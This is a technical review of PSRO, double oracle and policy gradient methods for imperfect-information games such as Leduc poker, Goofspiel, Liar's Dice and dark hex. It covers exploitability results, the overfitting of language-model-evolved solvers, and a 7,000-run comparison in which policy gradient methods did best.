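Ordinary double oracle had the lowest or tied-lowest exploitability in every row, although its output is a restricted equilibrium. One likely reason is that each of its best responses adds a new policy until the run ends. The other methods respond to the opponent's average, and this response may already be in the population. In Leduc poker, virtual double oracle's population had only about 130 policies after 200 responses.

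These results are consistent with the rises described earlier, since a restricted equilibrium can be a bad mixture during a run and still be a good training opponent. They also show that smoother play does not by itself lower exploitability for the same number of best responses. However, double oracle must solve a restricted game exactly at every iteration, which the multiplicative-weights methods avoid.

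### Adding errors to the best responses

Wang and colleagues also deliberately weakened the best responses, which isolates the effect of inexact responses from the other causes mixed into ordinary PSRO curves. In one version, the oracle finds an exact best response and then replaces its action with a random legal one at an average of 10% of the information sets. In the other, it draws ten opponents from the target mixture and finds an exact best response to those ten, much as a learner might train against a limited sample.

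They then compared online double oracle's equal weights with two alternatives, weights rebuilt from the full history and discounted weights. The table gives the exploitability of average play, again as a sum divided by the largest payoff.

| Game and responses | Equal weights | Full history | Best discount tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, exact | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.020 (discount 2) |
| Leduc, random actions | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.033 (discount 50) |
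| Leduc, sampled opponents | 0.061 | 0.089 | 0.056 (discount 50) |
| Goofspiel, exact | 0.344 | 0.260 | 0.226 (discount 50) |
| Goofspiel, random actions | 0.416 | 0.600 | 0.310 (discount 50) |
| Goofspiel, sampled opponents | 0.454 | 0.614 | 0.386 (discount 50) |

Using the full history is better than resetting when responses are exact, but worse in both games when they are flawed, probably because it gives too much weight to early policies whose measured success came from noise. A discount of 50 brings the weights much closer to those from a reset and gave the lowest exploitability in every row with flawed responses.

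The results in the last column are better than a user could expect, because Wang and colleagues chose each discount after seeing which one gave the lowest exploitability in the same runs. They recommend fixing the discount in advance or choosing it on separate games.

Weak responses sometimes improved the population. When online double oracle responded to samples of ten opponents in Leduc poker, its average play became about twice as exploitable, but the exploitability of its population's restricted equilibrium fell from 0.103 to 0.068. In Goofspiel, the restricted equilibrium's exploitability fell from 0.732 to 0.466. Drawing a fresh sample for each response probably produces more varied policies. In Liar's Dice, however, the restricted equilibrium's exploitability rose from 1.23 to 1.87.

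It is hard to find the cause of a rise in exploitability from a single curve, because the same flaw in the best responses can raise the exploitability of one mixture of a population and lower that of another.

### Solvers written by a language model

In 2026, Li and colleagues had a language model write new PSRO solvers in a search that used four games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. They then tested the resulting solvers on 14 more games, including larger versions of games from the first set. They computed best responses, payoffs and exploitability exactly, and the programs were deterministic, so a repeated run would give the same exploitability curve. Any rise in the curve therefore comes from the solvers, not from weak learning or noise. Some of the games have three or four players, and in those games low exploitability does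 not guarantee safety as it does with two players.

The evolved solvers were competitive with the best hand-designed ones across the 18 games. But the simpler version, which used a single rule for training and scoring, did better on the games the search had not used. The search had added complicated mechanisms that suited its four training games.

In the same study, Li and colleagues measured this effect more clearly for CFR by removing most of the mechanisms from the best evolved CFR program and comparing the result with the original. The simplified program was typically about six times as exploitable as the original on the four training games, but about 24% less exploitable on the other games. Both figures exclude the quarter of games with the highest results and the quarter with the lowest.

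Researchers often choose settings and report results on the same few small games. The 2024 experiments on Self-Play PSRO, for example, used Leduc poker both for tuning and for some of the results.

### A comparison of 7,000 runs

Researchers developed PSRO and methods based on fictitious play or CFR partly because they believed that ordinary self-play fails in games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) tests that belief in the largest exploitability comparison of its kind. It compares these methods with generic policy gradient algorithms, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected payoff.

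One of them, magnetic mirror descent, had already performed well in such games. Each update looks for the policy that maximises

expected payoff − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy)

The number α controls the pull towards the reference policy, and a smaller η makes each update smaller. If the reference policy chooses all actions equally often, the pull keeps play random. In rock-paper-scissors, this makes it hard for the policy to move all its probability to the latest counter, which works against the cycle from rock to paper to scissors.

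PPO, the standard algorithm that Ding used to train exploiters in Street Fighter, similarly rewards randomness and limits the size of each update. The researchers therefore expected that PPO and a related algorithm, PPG, would also do well with proper tuning. Earlier papers had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline.

To test this, they needed games that were large enough to require learning but small enough for exact exploitability. They chose five:

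| Game | Information sets | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark hex on a 3-by-3 board | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In the dark and phantom games, players cannot see each other's pieces. A player who tries to move to an occupied cell must choose another, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn.

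The released code calculates exact exploitability for all five games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. It stores strategies in a form much more compact than the game tree and generates payoffs as needed instead of storing the payoff matrix. For the board games, it divides the work among processor threads after the first two moves, which have 81 possible combinations. In Liar's Dice, bids are public and only the dice are hidden, so it can calculate payoffs separately for each public situation.

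Some researchers argue that Leduc poker is a poor substitute for large games. A learner in Leduc poker sees the same few situations repeatedly and has to get its action probabilities almost exactly right, whereas in a large game it must play well in a vast number of situations that it never met during training.

The comparison covered seven algorithms:

- neural fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play for neural networks;
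- PSRO in its original form;
- ESCHER, a learning method based on CFR;
- regularized Nash dynamics;
- the three generic policy gradient methods, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent.

For each algorithm in each game, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 settings usually did well partly by luck. The study included 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs of 10 million steps each, and took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

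The generic policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall, and their results were similar to one another. Neural fictitious self-play and regularized Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game, and PSRO did poorly in abrupt dark hex and both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe.

PSRO's only real success was in dark hex, where some runs found an equilibrium and others with the same settings did not. The first player can win every game of dark hex with one deterministic plan. The second player always loses to that plan, so none of its strategies can do worse than the game's value. PSRO therefore does not have to find the right mixture for either player. The other four games have values strictly between −1 and 1, so neither player has a plan that always wins.

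### What the large comparison leaves open

The result is strong evidence that PSRO and related methods are not necessary for low exploitability in hidden-information games, but weaker evidence about why PSRO did badly. The study reports only final exploitability, so it does not show whether exploitability rose during training.

The training budget is one possible explanation. In 13-card Goofspiel, Zhang and colleagues gave each best response 2.4 million steps. At that rate, 10 million steps would allow only about four responses, so PSRO would have to stop long before its population was complete. Preliminary experiments in the 2025 study suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. A longer run might narrow the gap, but needing more training is a disadvantage.

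The starting settings may also have favoured the policy gradient methods. The researchers took most settings from the defaults in each algorithm's published code and multiplied them by random powers of two. But they gave all three policy gradient methods a reward for randomness that had already worked well for magnetic mirror descent in games of this kind. If good settings for the other algorithms were far from the defaults, the search may have missed them.

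The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games resemble one another. They also tested only one algorithm from each older family, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. They published all 7,000 runs and the exploitability code so that others could test those variants.

Later experiments on PSRO variants have mostly compared newer population methods with older ones. Global PSRO clearly improved on the original PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel, and discounted virtual double oracle improved on online double oracle in several small games. Neither comparison included PPO trained by ordinary self-play or used the five large games, so these results don't show that the newer methods can beat a well-tuned policy gradient method.

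Holeček and Lisý have already used the released code for phantom tic-tac-toe. Running Global PSRO on the same five games, with the same budget and a similar amount of tuning, would compare it directly with the policy gradient methods. Plotting the exploitability of its reported mixture and of its population at each checkpoint would show whether any rise came from the choice of mixture.
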